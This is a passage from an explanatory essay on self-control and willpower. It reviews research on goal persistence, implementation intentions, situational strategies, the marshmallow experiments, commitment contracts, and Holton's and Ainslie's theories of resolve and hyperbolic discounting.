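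A player can have two reasons to switch. Another creature may become more plentiful, which the experimenters call temptation, or the one she is collecting may become scarce, which they call frustration. Both influenced players less as their nets filled, but the effect of temptation declined more. Someone with a nearly full net of crab would still notice that the crab were running out, but an abundance of octopus had much less effect on her.

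To measure attention separately, the experimenters had the same people play again outside the scanner, with an extra task before each choice. The three creatures flashed up in random places for half a second, and players had to click where each had been. They were faster and more accurate for the creature they were collecting, although they knew this task had no effect on the offers. The longer they had been collecting it, the more accurately they located it, while their accuracy for the other two did not change. Players with a bigger advantage for the creature they were collecting tended to stick with it too long in the main game. The correlation was 0.50, though with only thirty people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.73.

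In the brain scans, many regions tracked progress while players were choosing, but between choices the clearest signal was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Players with a stronger signal there stayed longer than they should have (0.46) and favoured their own creature more in the attention task (0.48). The anterior cingulate cortex, a neighbouring region, became more active as switching became more worthwhile. As the net filled up, activity in the ventral striatum, which is involved in reward, stopped reflecting the value of the alternatives but still reflected the value of the current creature.

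This signal might partly reflect value rather than commitment. A nearly full net is worth more than an empty one, and *Can we have a second helping?*, a preregistered replication of an earlier study, found that vmPFC activity tracks how much people value the foods they are choosing between. In their main scan analysis, Holton and colleagues counted any overlap between progress and value as an effect of progress, so the result doesn't rule out Aenugu and O'Doherty's suggestion that progress makes a goal more valuable.

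### Patients who gave up at the right time

Scans can show that brain activity goes along with persistence, but not that it causes it. Eleanor Holton and colleagues therefore recruited 26 people with damage in various parts of the brain and analysed the 23 who understood and completed the game. In a search of the whole brain, they found only one area, in the vmPFC, where damage was significantly linked to less over-persistence. Five patients had damage there. In four of them, the damage included the spot where activity had tracked progress in the scans, and those four persisted less than both the other patients and healthy people of similar age.

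These five patients responded to the offers as consistently as everyone else, so they were not playing at random. The forward-planning program also described their choices best. They gave up on nets when it made sense to, and as a result they filled a net in about 0.8 fewer turns than the other patients. They also took about 0.3 fewer turns than healthy people, but a difference that small could easily be chance. It is still surprising that people with brain damage did at least as well as healthy players.

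Five patients is very few, and the experimenters did not preregister either study. Still, the patients' results and the scans of other people pointed to the same area.

The game also suits people who give up easily, because good alternatives keep appearing and a net takes only about seven turns to fill. The student, by contrast, will not be offered a better exam on Wednesday. Holton and colleagues think that narrowing one's options is probably useful in ordinary life because it saves effort and gives behaviour some structure over time. Damage to this part of the brain also has drawbacks. In her thesis, Holton found that patients with medial prefrontal damage did worse at a four-in-a-row board game, mainly because they overlooked relevant parts of the board.

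### Why stronger focus is not always better

A system that holds goals has to resist irrelevant changes and respond to relevant ones. Miller and Cohen point out that people with prefrontal damage can fail at either. Some are easily distracted, while others perseverate, meaning they keep doing something after it stops being appropriate. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, for example, patients learn to sort cards by one rule, such as colour, but struggle to adapt when the rule changes.

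A simple model shows why it is hard both to resist distractions and to change goals quickly. Suppose a goal's hold on attention has a strength between 0 and 10, and distractions have pulls spread evenly over the same range. Each distraction whose pull is stronger than the hold breaks through and wastes a second. When the person has to change goals, the old goal's hold takes a tenth of a second per point to wear off. A hold of 4 lets through 60% of distractions and makes each switch take 0.4 seconds. A hold of 9 lets through 10%, but each switch takes 0.9 seconds.

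| Situation | Time lost with a hold of 4 | Time lost with a hold of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 distractions, 10 switches | 64 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 10 distractions, 100 switches | 46 seconds | 91 seconds |

A student revising in a noisy flat is in the first situation, and a receptionist is in the second. Neither setting is better in general.

Researchers often picture a goal as a ball resting in a basin. A deeper basin keeps the ball in place when something knocks it, but makes it harder to move the ball on purpose. Musslick, Bizyaeva and colleagues (2019) modeled this mathematically in *Stability-Flexibility Dilemma in Cognitive Control*. In their model, limits on control make the basins shallower, which makes people more distractible but also quicker to change tasks. A limit on willpower may therefore have some use.

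*A Neural Network Model of Continual Learning with Cognitive Control* (2022) reports a similar effect in an artificial network. With strong control, the network did well when it practised one task at a time and badly when the tasks were mixed. When the experimenters weakened the control signal, the network no longer had trouble with mixed tasks and still did well on one task at a time, so moderate control gave it most of both benefits. It lost the ability to do well on one task at a time only when it had no control at all.

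People may be able to partly escape the trade-off too. *Control dilemma* (Qiao, Zhang and Chen, 2023) reports evidence that the trade-off is real. But *Modeling of control over task switching and cross-task interference* (Geddert, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2025) found that the model that best predicted behaviour treated stability and flexibility as two separate abilities, with the trade-off between them varying by person and situation. The preprint *Adapting to the flexibility-stability trade-off through experience, not instructions* describes four experiments in which 650 people received instructions to handle two tasks either flexibly or stably. The instructions made no difference. People who switched quickly were more prone to interference at first, but this pattern faded with practice. *Balancing Cognitive Flexibility and Stability* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rewarded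 for switching tasks later chose to switch more often. So the student probably can't become more focused just by deciding to, but she may be able to learn to.

### Will, absorption and getting stuck

Attention can hold a goal in place without much help from the will. In the Cognitive Science Society's *What Keeps Us Committed*, Kaufmann, Fanghella and Michael describe two researchers working late in a lab. One is so absorbed in her results that she never notices temptations and doesn't have to resist them. The other is exhausted and forcing himself through the last trials. They call the first engaged commitment and the second gritted-teeth commitment, and they think people move between the two.

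Biased competition explains both effortless and effortful focus as one goal winning over its rivals. They differ in how strong the rivals are and how much support the goal needs. In the Stroop task, reading the word takes little control and naming the ink color takes a lot, but an observer can't tell from a correct answer alone how much control it took. Similarly, a student who reads a chapter for three hours may have resisted a game all evening or forgotten about it. To find out, an observer would have to make the chapter duller or the game more attractive and see whether she kept reading.

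Perseveration is easier to tell apart, because it shows up when circumstances change. A patient who keeps sorting cards by colour after the rule has changed is persisting, but his behaviour no longer serves the task. The players in the fishing game were somewhere in between. They did abandon nets, especially when their own creature ran out, and the experimenters shuffled the positions of the creatures on every turn, so players weren't just pressing the same button. But they also passed up better offers that they could see. Their persistence was sensitive to whether the goal was still going well, and less sensitive to whether something else had become better. (When someone ought to give up a goal is a further question.)

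The same mechanism would also protect the goal of playing the game. If the student starts a match at seven, she will attend to the other players and recall the map, and by nine she may no longer think of the textbook. She may be as focused as on any evening of study, but on the wrong goal. She exercises her will only if her attention protects the goal she settled on and she can return to that goal after something else has taken over.

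## Preparing for temptation before it comes

When the student settles on her goal on Sunday afternoon, she can also prepare for Monday evening. She can decide exactly what will prompt her to start studying, change what will be in front of her at seven, or make playing so difficult or expensive that she won't do it.

### If-then plans

A student who resolves, "I will study every evening," has a goal but hasn't decided when to get up from the table. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed adding an "implementation intention", a plan of the form "if situation X arises, then I will do Y". She could decide, "If I put my dinner plate in the sink, then I will pick up my bag and walk to the library."

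In *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026) require a plan to have a cue that the person can perceive, a response she can carry out directly, and a clear link between the two. "I will study on Monday at seven" lacks a good cue, because nothing in her kitchen changes at seven and she may not look at the clock. The plate is a better cue because it will be in her hands. "Then I will pick up my bag" is a better response than "then I will revise chapter three", because to revise she would first have to find her notes, and she could forget what she was doing on the way.

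*The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) describes two reasons, suggested by laboratory experiments, why such a cue leads to action with little thought. Forming the plan makes the cue easier to notice and remember. It also links the cue to the action in memory, so that encountering the cue prompts the action without a new decision. An if-then plan is supposed to create this habit-like link in a few minutes, without the repetition a habit usually needs. The student needs such a link because by Monday her Sunday enthusiasm will have faded, but she will still have the habit of picking up the controller.

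If the link is automatic, it should work even when a person is thinking about something else. Yu-kai Chou's *Implementation Intentions*, a guide for product designers, describes a 2001 test of this by Brandstätter, Lengfelder and Gollwitzer. They gave people a demanding second task to do while waiting for the cue. People with an if-then plan still responded to the cue faster than people with only the goal, and they did no worse on the second task.

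The cue can also be the temptation itself. The student might plan, "If I start thinking about the game, then I will ignore the thought and read the next paragraph." *Implementation intentions and shielding goal striving from unwanted thoughts and feelings* (Achtziger, Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2008) describes two field experiments on plans of this kind. Dieters who planned how to respond to cravings for junk food cut their snacking more than dieters with only a goal, and tennis players who planned for distracting thoughts and feelings played better.

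### How much if-then plans help

In 1997 Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter asked students to name projects they meant to finish over the Christmas holidays. For difficult projects, 62% of those who had planned when and where to act succeeded, compared with 22% of those who had not. Planning made little difference to easy projects (84% against 78%). These students had chosen whether to plan, so the planners may have been keener. But students in a second study, who were assigned plans, also benefited greatly.

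*Implementation intentions and goal achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests and found that making a plan had an average effect of d = 0.65. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Suppose half of students without a plan study on a given evening. If readiness to study follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.65 would mean that about 74% of students with a plan study.

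The estimate has since fallen. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) analysed 642 tests. The Behavioral Scientist, a website that summarises such research, gives the overall average effect as 0.36, and 0.27 for changes in behaviour. The other tests measured things like thoughts and feelings. An effect of 0.27 would take the student's group from 50% to about 61%.

Even these figures may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish experiments that worked. Sheeran and colleagues found strong signs of this and tried two corrections. The first, trim-and-fill, estimates how many small studies with disappointing results are missing and adds imaginary ones in their place. It left the average almost unchanged, at 0.35. The second averages over many models of how journals might select results, and it cut the estimate to 0.15, with a plausible range from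 0.08 to 0.22. Trim-and-fill is known to correct too little when journals select for statistical significance, so the lower figure deserves more weight. At 0.15, about 56% of the planners would study, which is a small gain, though a plan takes only a minute to write.

Research on diet has followed the same course. Melum and Martiny-Huenger list three earlier meta-analyses with average effects of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26, the last of which fell to 0.12 after correction for publication bias. Their own meta-analysis compares only people who made strict if-then plans with people who received the same encouragement to eat more fruit and vegetables but made no such plan. Across 12 comparisons with 2,399 adults, the planners reported eating 0.29 of a portion more a day, roughly 23 grams, but nobody checked what they actually ate.

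Sheeran and colleagues found that plans had larger effects when they used the if-then format, when people were highly motivated to reach the goal, and when people rehearsed them. Yu-kai Chou reports average effects of 0.43 for if-then plans and 0.29 for other formats, and 0.45 for rehearsed plans and 0.33 for unrehearsed ones. But these averages come from different experiments, which also differ in other ways. Melum and Martiny-Huenger point out that Sheeran and colleagues counted a plan as if-then only when they could find out what it said. That is more likely in laboratory studies, where the experimenter supplies the wording, than in field studies where people write their own plans. Part of the if-then format's advantage may therefore come from testing people in a laboratory.

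Breitwieser and Reinelt found an average effect of 0.31 in 42 studies of children. The effect was larger in younger children and, in some of their analyses, in children with ADHD. This fits the idea that a cue can partly replace a person's own self-control, although results varied a lot between studies.

An if-then plan fails if its cue never occurs, as when the student eats at a friend's flat and doesn't put a plate in her own sink. Vague cues such as "when I have some free time" have the same weakness, because no particular moment counts as the cue. A plan also can't replace a missing goal, so it will do little for someone who doesn't much care about the exam. A person can also make too many plans. Amy Dalton and Stephen Spiller reported in *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2012) that detailed planning helped people who had one goal but not people who had six, apparently because planning for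 all six made them notice how hard it would be to fit everything in.

### Changing the situation

Even with a plan for handling the game, the student still has the game in the room. In *Situational Strategies for Self-Control* (2016), Angela Duckworth, Tamar Gendler and James Gross describe how an urge develops and where a person can interrupt it. A person is in a situation, attends to part of it, judges what she sees and begins to respond. Her response changes the situation, and the cycle repeats. If the student glances at the console, remembers last night's match and picks up the controller "just to check something", the urge to play is stronger than it was a minute earlier.

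Their process model has five stages at which she can act:

- **Situation selection.** She studies in the library, where there is no console.
- **Situation modification.** She stays at home but puts the console in a cupboard and logs out of her account.
- **Attentional deployment.** The console is in view, so she turns her chair to face the wall.
- **Cognitive change.** She thinks about the game differently, for instance as the same map she has already played two hundred times.
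- **Response modulation.** She wants to play and stops her hand from reaching for the controller.

Suppression belongs mainly to the last stage, though refusing to think about a temptation is also a way of directing attention. Duckworth, Gendler and Gross argue that acting early is usually easier because the urge has had less time to grow. For example, a student who goes to the library may not have to resist anything all evening.

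Duckworth, White and colleagues tested this in *A stitch in time* (2016). They assigned high-school students at random to change their surroundings to remove temptations, to resist temptations directly, or to use no particular strategy. Over the following week, the students who changed their surroundings were the most likely to meet their study goals. A second experiment with college students also favoured changing the surroundings, partly because those students felt less tempted. The experiments lasted only a week and relied on students' own reports, and a student who has gone to the trouble of hiding her phone may be reluctant to report that it made no difference. Hofmann and Inzlicht (2026), in *Self-Regulation*, still count it as an open question whether early strategies work better than later ones. (Studies of daily life bear on it too, by asking whether people with good self-control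 simply meet fewer temptations.)

Changing the situation takes foresight. The student has to put the console away before she wants it, when the precaution may seem unnecessary. A temptation is also hard to avoid when it comes with something she needs, such as a laptop that holds both her lecture notes and the game. In such cases, she has to rely on the later stages. The best-known evidence about two of them, attention and cognitive change, comes from experiments with small children and sweets.

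### The marshmallow experiments

In the late 1960s, the psychologist Walter Mischel began testing children aged about three to five at Stanford University's nursery school. An experimenter showed a child two treats and asked which the child preferred. He then said that he had to leave the room. If the child waited until he came back by himself, the child would get the preferred treat. The child could call him back at any time, but would then get only the other one. He returned after 15 minutes if the child had not called him. (In the best-known version the choice is between one marshmallow now and two later, but the early experiments used several kinds of treat.)

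Mischel wanted to know what makes waiting easier. In 1970 he and Ebbe Ebbesen tested 32 children, leaving both treats, one treat, or neither in view. Children waited longest when they could see neither. The researchers had expected that seeing the treats would help, by reminding children what they were waiting for.

Two years later, Mischel, Ebbesen and Antonette Zeiss left the treats in view and gave some children something else to do or think about. In another experiment they hid the treats and asked some of the children to think about them.

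| Experiment | Treats | What the child had to do or think about | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Both in view | Nothing suggested | About 1 minute |
| 1970 | One in view | Nothing suggested | About 5 minutes |
| 1970 | Neither in view | Nothing suggested | About 11 minutes |
| 1972 | Both in view | Nothing suggested | About half a minute |
| 1972 | Both in view | A toy to play with | About 8½ minutes |
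| 1972 | Both in view | Fun things to think about | About 12 minutes |
| 1972 | Neither in view | The treats | Under 1 minute |

Hiding the treats helped children wait only because it kept them from thinking about the treats. Children who thought about hidden treats gave up as quickly as those who were looking at them, but children with something pleasant to think about could wait for most of 15 minutes with a marshmallow in view.

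How children thought about the treats affected how long they could wait. In 1975, Mischel and Nancy Baker asked some children to imagine that marshmallows were white, puffy clouds and that pretzels were little brown logs. They asked others to think about how chewy or crunchy the treats would be. The children who pictured clouds and logs waited more than twice as long. In the process model, using a toy or fun thoughts as a distraction is attentional deployment, and picturing marshmallows as clouds is cognitive change.

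Trust also affects how long children wait. In *Rational snacking* (2013), Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin had an experimenter promise 28 children better art supplies. The experimenter brought the supplies to half of them, but came back to the other half and apologised that there were none. When the children then took the marshmallow test, the first group waited about 12 minutes on average and the second about 3. Children who have just seen an adult break a promise have a good reason not to wait for a second marshmallow, so a short wait does not always show poor self-control.

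### Do the waiting times predict later life?

Mischel's group contacted the families again years later and found that children who had waited longer seemed to be doing better. In 1990, Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Philip Peake reported that waiting times correlated with scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, at 0.42 for the verbal part and 0.57 for mathematics. These figures made the test famous, but they come from only the 35 children who had waited with the treats in view and no advice about what to think. With so few children, the true correlation for mathematics could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.75. Most had grown up around Stanford University, so they weren't typical.

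Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan used a much larger and more varied sample in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (2018). Their data covered 918 American children who had taken a seven-minute version of the test at about four and a half, and they concentrated on the more than 500 whose mothers had no college degree. In this group, school achievement at 15 was about a tenth of a standard deviation higher for each extra minute a child had waited. That link was about half as strong as in the original studies, and it shrank by two-thirds when the researchers accounted for family background, home environment and early cognitive ability. Waiting times had little relation to behaviour problems at 15.

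Jessica Sperber, Deborah Vandell, Duncan and Watts followed 702 members of this sample to age 26 in *Delay of gratification and adult outcomes* (2024). Those who had waited longer as children had slightly more education and a slightly lower body mass index, with correlations of about 0.17 in size. After the researchers adjusted for background, almost none of the links they tested was statistically significant. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2020) traced 113 of the original Stanford children into their forties and similarly found that waiting times at nursery school did not predict outcomes such as wealth.

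However, adjusting for background can remove too much, as Armin Falk, Fabian Kosse and Pia Pinger argued in a 2020 response to Watts and colleagues. If a child waits partly because she can think of clever ways to distract herself, then cognitive ability is part of what helps her wait, and adjusting for it hides some of the effect of waiting well. They also noted that under a seven-minute limit, a child who could wait eight minutes gets the same score as one who could wait fifteen. Both points are fair, but even before any adjustment, a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the differences between people, which is too little to support the popular idea that a few minutes with a marshmallow reveal a child's future.

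How long the children waited is only weakly linked to their later lives, but that does not cast doubt on the experimental results. Mischel randomly assigned children to different conditions, and they waited far longer when they could not see the treats or were thinking about something else. The student can use that result without knowing how long she would have waited at age four.

### Ulysses and precommitment

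Precommitment means acting now to remove an option one expects to be tempted by, or to make it harder or less attractive to choose. It often works by changing the situation in a way that is hard to undo. A student who gives her console to her sister until the exam can't take it back the next day, as she could if she had put it in a cupboard.

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go. He does beg, and they tighten the ropes. He relied on knowing that his preferences would change, and most people have some experience of this. Amaya (2020), in *The Science of Self-Control*, gives the example of someone who decides at night to get up early and study for an exam, then stays in bed when the alarm goes off. (Hyperbolic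 discounting, in which the appeal of a reward rises steeply as it gets close, is one explanation.)

In a 2018 experiment with 657 participants in an online statistics course, Richard Patterson gave some of them software that let them set a daily limit in advance on their time on distracting websites. They spent 24% more time on the course than students without it, got higher grades (by 0.29 of a standard deviation) and were 40% more likely to finish. Other students got a tool that offered to block distracting sites when they opened the course page, and it had no detectable effect. This suggests that the timing of the decision matters, although the two tools also differed in other ways.

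Economists have mostly studied precommitment with money. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered 710 customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or target amount they had chosen. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, so its main attraction was the restriction, and 28% of those offered it opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among all the customers assigned to receive the offer, including those who declined it, than in a control group.

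A deposit contract has a harsher penalty, because a person who breaks it loses the money. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered one to smokers in the Philippines. The smokers paid money into an account that earned no interest for six months, then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave the other deposits to charity. Only 11% of the smokers offered the contract signed it, and about two-thirds of them lost their deposits. But smokers offered the contract were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, and a surprise test six months later found a similar difference. If the offer affected only the people who signed, it raised their chance of quitting by about 27 percentage points (3 divided by 0.11).

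Contracts that few people sign can't help many people. Scott Halpern and colleagues compared deposits with rewards in a 2015 trial with 2,538 employees of an American pharmacy company and their friends and relatives. In the reward programmes, people could earn about $800 for giving up smoking. In the deposit programmes, they put down $150 of their own money and could earn it back together with $650. The results depended heavily on who was willing to join:

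| | Rewards only | Deposit and rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the offer | 90% | 14% |
| Abstained for six months, among those who accepted | 17% | 52% |
| Abstained for six months, among everyone offered | 16% | 10% |

With usual care, 6% abstained. Much of the gap between 17% and 52% arises because only determined smokers will risk $150. After allowing for this, Halpern and colleagues estimated that among people who would accept either programme, deposits raised the success rate by about 13 percentage points over rewards. Deposits thus worked better for these people, but rewards helped more people overall.

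### When a commitment contract does harm

Nearly half of the people who put down a deposit in Halpern's trial still failed. Anett John studied this problem in *When Commitment Fails* (2020), another savings experiment in the Philippines. Customers committed to regular payments and chose their own penalty for missing them. Of those offered the account, 27% accepted. Average savings rose considerably, but 55% of the customers who opened an account defaulted and paid the penalty, often soon afterwards. John suggests that many knew they had a problem with self-control but underestimated it, and so chose penalties too small to work.

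A contract can raise the success rate and still leave the people who sign it worse off. Suppose keeping to her study plan is worth £200 to a student, who has a 30% chance of doing so, and she signs a contract that takes a £60 deposit if she fails. If the deposit raises her chance to 50%, she gains £40 on average from studying (a fifth of £200) and loses £30 on average in forfeits (half of £60), so she comes out £10 ahead. If it raises her chance only to 40%, she gains £20 and loses £36, so she is £16 worse off on average, even though an experimenter would record a ten-point improvement in studying.

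People are also not very good at judging whether they need a commitment contract. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered 1,248 gym members contracts that penalised them for going too rarely. Many accepted, and they did exercise more. But about half of those who accepted also took up a contract that penalised them for going too *often*, which makes little sense for someone trying to exercise more. Accepting a contract was only weakly related to how severe a person's self-control problem was. Some people apparently sign because the offer sounds sensible or because they misunderstand it, so a high take-up rate is poor evidence that people need the contract.

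### Which method suits which temptation

Few experiments compare these methods directly, so the choice has to rest largely on how each one works and what happens when it fails. Knowing how people usually give in to temptation also helps.

An if-then plan suits the student if she would happily study once she remembered to but keeps drifting into laundry and email. She needs a prompt, and penalties would add little. A plan also suits temptations she can't remove, such as a friend's invitation or the thought of the game, because she can decide in advance how to respond. She loses almost nothing if the plan fails, so even a small average effect makes it worth trying.

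A student who means to study but starts playing because the console is there should put it away or study somewhere else. The marshmallow experiments suggest that someone who would otherwise wait patiently can give in when the temptation is in plain view. Putting the console away once means she doesn't have to rely on a plan to ignore it every time she looks up.

Precommitment makes sense for a student who knows from experience that she will undo her own precautions. It suits temptations she can predict and goals someone else can check. Quitting smoking fits well because a test can detect nicotine, but "studying properly" fits badly because she could sit in the library for three hours and read nothing. Precommitment is also a poor choice when she might have a good reason to change course. Under a deposit contract with no exception for illness, for example, she would lose her deposit if flu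 kept her from studying. Where possible, she should block the tempting option rather than stake money on her success, because if she gives her games console to her sister and still doesn't study, she loses an evening but no money.

She can also combine these methods, for example by planning, "If I put my dinner plate in the sink, then I will give my flatmate the controller." The easier methods do little harm when they fail, so she can start by making a plan and putting the console in a cupboard. If she takes it back out on Thursday, she can ask her sister to keep it.

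## Holding to a resolution while tempted

On Thursday the student takes the console back out of the cupboard. By seven the game is loading, and she wants to play more than she wants to read chapter three. She might still go to her desk, but it isn't obvious how she would manage it.

Richard Holton thinks she would keep her resolution by not reconsidering what she decided on Sunday. George Ainslie thinks she would keep it by seeing tonight's choice as a test case for later evenings. The philosopher Chandra Sripada thinks she could also block her desire to play directly, even while it is her strongest desire.

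### Rehearsing a resolution without reopening it

At seven in the evening, the student might think, "I'm studying every evening until the exam, because I want to pass." In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton calls this rehearsal. The student has reminded herself of her resolution and her reason for it, and the resolution is still in force. If she instead thinks, "Is it really worth studying tonight?", she is reconsidering. This suspends the resolution, even if she ends up keeping it, because for the moment she hasn't settled what she will do. Holton compares a resolution to the bolts on a sluice. You can inspect the bolts safely, but if you take them out just to feel the force of the water, you may not get them back in.

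People can rarely keep a resolution without thinking about it at all, though that would be safer still. A man who forces himself out of bed at six every morning to run may eventually do it without thinking, and by then he no longer needs willpower. Until then, keeping a resolution usually means overcoming a habit. The student has to notice when her hand goes to the controller, so she can't put the game out of her mind completely. But the more she dwells on what she is missing, the more easily she slips from rehearsing her resolution into reconsidering it.

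Trying not to think about the game would probably backfire, since people who try to suppress a thought tend to think about it more. Holton suggests that she can control a long train of thought better than a single idea. Hardly anyone can obey an instruction not to think of the number two, but nearly everyone can obey one not to multiply two large numbers. The idea of playing will likewise occur to her whatever she does, but talking herself into it takes several steps, and she can stop partway through. She has to recall that Tuesday's chapter went well, work out that she could catch up on Saturday, and conclude that one evening won't matter.

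Holton found similar advice in Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who taught that the sin lies in dwelling on an evil thought rather than in having it. Holton knew of no experiments on this, and he admitted the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that most people are glad of an excuse to stop multiplying, whereas reasons for playing a game are pleasant to think about.

In Holton's later work, the refusal to reconsider becomes part of the resolution itself. Reviewing Holton's 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Ginet explains that Holton takes a resolution to consist of two intentions. On Sunday the student formed an intention to study on Thursday, and a second intention not to abandon the first if she felt like playing.

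### How temptation changes judgement

Holton argues that temptation affects judgement as well as desire, so reconsidering a resolution while tempted can do harm. A student who decided on Sunday to study may be tempted at seven to play and sincerely conclude that playing is best, although she would not have thought so on Sunday and will not think so on Friday. If temptation left her judgement alone and nothing else had changed, she would reach the same answer as on Sunday and lose only a minute.

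His most direct evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Karniol and Miller. People who concentrated on the benefits of holding out became more likely to give in, because they judged those benefits less valuable while tempted. So even reviewing her reasons for studying can be risky for the student. But this happened only when the rewards for holding out and giving in were roughly comparable. When the reward for holding out was much larger, thinking about it seemed to strengthen people's resolve. A student whose university place depends on the exam may therefore benefit from thinking about that place at seven.

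Holton also draws on Mischel's marshmallow experiments, where he thinks the sight of the treats provoked reconsideration. Some of the children who waited longest spent most of the time distracting themselves, but occasionally did something like rehearsal, telling themselves, "I'm waiting for the two cookies." This evidence is weaker, because seeing a marshmallow may simply make a child want it more. The experimenters measured how long the children waited, but a child can give in without changing her mind about what is best.

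Strong appetites can affect unrelated choices. Ainslie cites research in which sexual arousal made people more willing to take a small sum of money soon instead of a larger sum later. This too is evidence about what people prefer rather than what they judge best, but it suggests that a decision made under strong desire can be unreliable.

As Ginet reports, Holton thinks that a shift in judgement is typical of ordinary temptation but not of addiction. Addicts often take a drug while still judging that they shouldn't. If he is right, declining to reconsider protects a student from talking herself into a game, but an addict may need protection from something other than bad arguments. (Whether it is reasonable to refuse to reconsider is a separate question.)

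### Is willpower more than a strong intention?

A simpler theory is that the student acts on whichever is stronger, her resolution or her desire to play. Holton objects, as he did to explanations by desire alone, that keeping a resolution feels like a struggle.

He also cites evidence that recovering alcoholics are more likely to relapse when they are depressed, anxious or tired, and that these states make it harder to keep resolutions about food, cigarettes and other drugs. It is simpler to suppose that these states weaken one ability people use to keep all their resolutions than that they strengthen each desire separately. Bad moods also tend to make dieters want to eat more and other people want to eat less, which suggests that the mood affects the resolution and not the appetite. This comparison is imperfect, since dieters may be hungrier to begin with.

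Holton compares predicting whether someone will keep a resolution to predicting how fast he will run a mile. It helps to know how much he wants to run fast, but also what shape he is in. A person has to want to use her willpower, at least a little, but if it is strong, a weak desire to be resolute may be enough. Holton admits, however, that the laboratory experiments he cites for a distinct ability give no evidence that it works by blocking reconsideration. (Those experiments also concern whether the ability tires with use, which is a dispute of its own.)

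### Why preferences reverse

Ainslie starts with the change in what the student wants. On Wednesday she preferred to spend Thursday evening studying, and on Thursday she prefers to play. He explains this by the way people discount rewards, which means valuing them less the longer they have to wait. In experiments with people and other animals, value has tended to fall with delay along a hyperbola:

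V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is what the reward would be worth immediately, D is the delay in days, and k measures impatience. With k = 1, a one-day delay halves the reward's value.

Suppose an evening of play gives the student 50 units of value right away. An evening of study gives her 120, but only two days later, when her class has a quiz on the chapter.

| When she compares them | Playing | Studying |
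|---|---|---|
| The evening before | 50 / (1 + 1) = 25 | 120 / (1 + 3) = 30 |
| At the moment of choice | 50 / (1 + 0) = 50 | 120 / (1 + 2) = 40 |

The evening before, she prefers studying, but when the time comes she prefers playing, even though neither reward has changed. Over that day, she comes to value playing twice as much and studying only a third more. On these figures, her preference reverses about ten hours before the game, a little before nine in the morning.

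The standard economic model instead assumes exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same proportion of its value for each day of delay. If it keeps a fraction d of its value per day, studying is worth 120 × d² / 50 times as much as playing, however far away the evening is. Her preference therefore depends on d but doesn't change as the evening approaches. If d is 0.7, studying is worth about 1.18 times as much as playing and she prefers to study, while if d is 0.6, it is worth about 0.86 times as much and she prefers to play.

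*Breakdown of Will*, a review of Ainslie's book of the same name, gives the example of Cheever, who at noon prefers whiskey to a productive evening or time with his daughter. The standard assumption implies that he preferred the whiskey at every earlier time too. He would then never have planned to stay sober and would have no resolution to break.

A reversal could have causes other than hyperbolic discounting. Some researchers think that a reward has a "hot" component, which depends on aroused appetite and loses value quickly with delay, and a "cool" component, which loses value slowly. Even if both components follow exponential curves, their sum can produce a reversal. Ainslie replies that people also procrastinate over things that arouse no appetite, and make impatient choices about money that is months away.

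The hyperbola doesn't fit everyone either. In some studies of financial choices, exponential curves fitted about half of adults better. Ainslie suggests that these people discounted hyperbolically as children and have since learned to compensate. This is possible, but without following people from childhood, it is hard to tell those who learned to compensate from those who never discounted hyperbolically.

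### Choosing for several evenings at once

Now suppose that at seven on Thursday the student has to make a single choice for three evenings in a row. The value of playing on all three is 50 + 25 + 16.7 = 91.7, and the value of studying on all three is 40 + 30 + 24 = 94. So she prefers to study, even though she could start the first game immediately. Monterosso and Ainslie call this effect choice bundling in *The behavioral economics of will in recovery from addiction*.

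For tonight alone, playing wins by 10. Studying wins by 5 tomorrow and by 7.3 on Saturday, and the total of 12.3 is just enough to outweigh tonight's 10. With only tonight and tomorrow counted, playing would still win by 75 to 70.

Bundling does not change an exponential discounter's choice. With d = 0.6, playing is worth more than studying, by 50 to 43.2 for one evening and by 98 to 84.7 for three. The ratio stays the same because adding evenings multiplies both totals by the same number.

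The student doesn't have to choose for all three evenings at once, though. She could play tonight and study on Friday and Saturday, which is worth 50 + 30 + 24 = 104, more than studying on all three. Ainslie accepts that a plan allowing one exception now will always look best, but the student has reason to doubt that she will follow it. On Friday she will face the same choice with the same excuse available, so if she plays tonight, she can expect to play then too.

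In what Ainslie calls recursive self-prediction, the student predicts her later choices from her present one, and the prediction changes what she does now. He compares her successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but all do better if they keep cooperating.

Over three evenings, playing tonight gains her 10, and studying on the other two is worth 12.3 more than playing. For the link between tonight's choice and later ones to make her study tonight, she would have to believe that playing lowers her chance of studying on those two evenings by more than 81 percentage points, which is implausible. Over forty-two evenings, studying on the later ones is worth about 138 more than playing, so a drop of just over 7 points would be enough. Ainslie's mechanism is therefore much more plausible for a long series than for a short one.

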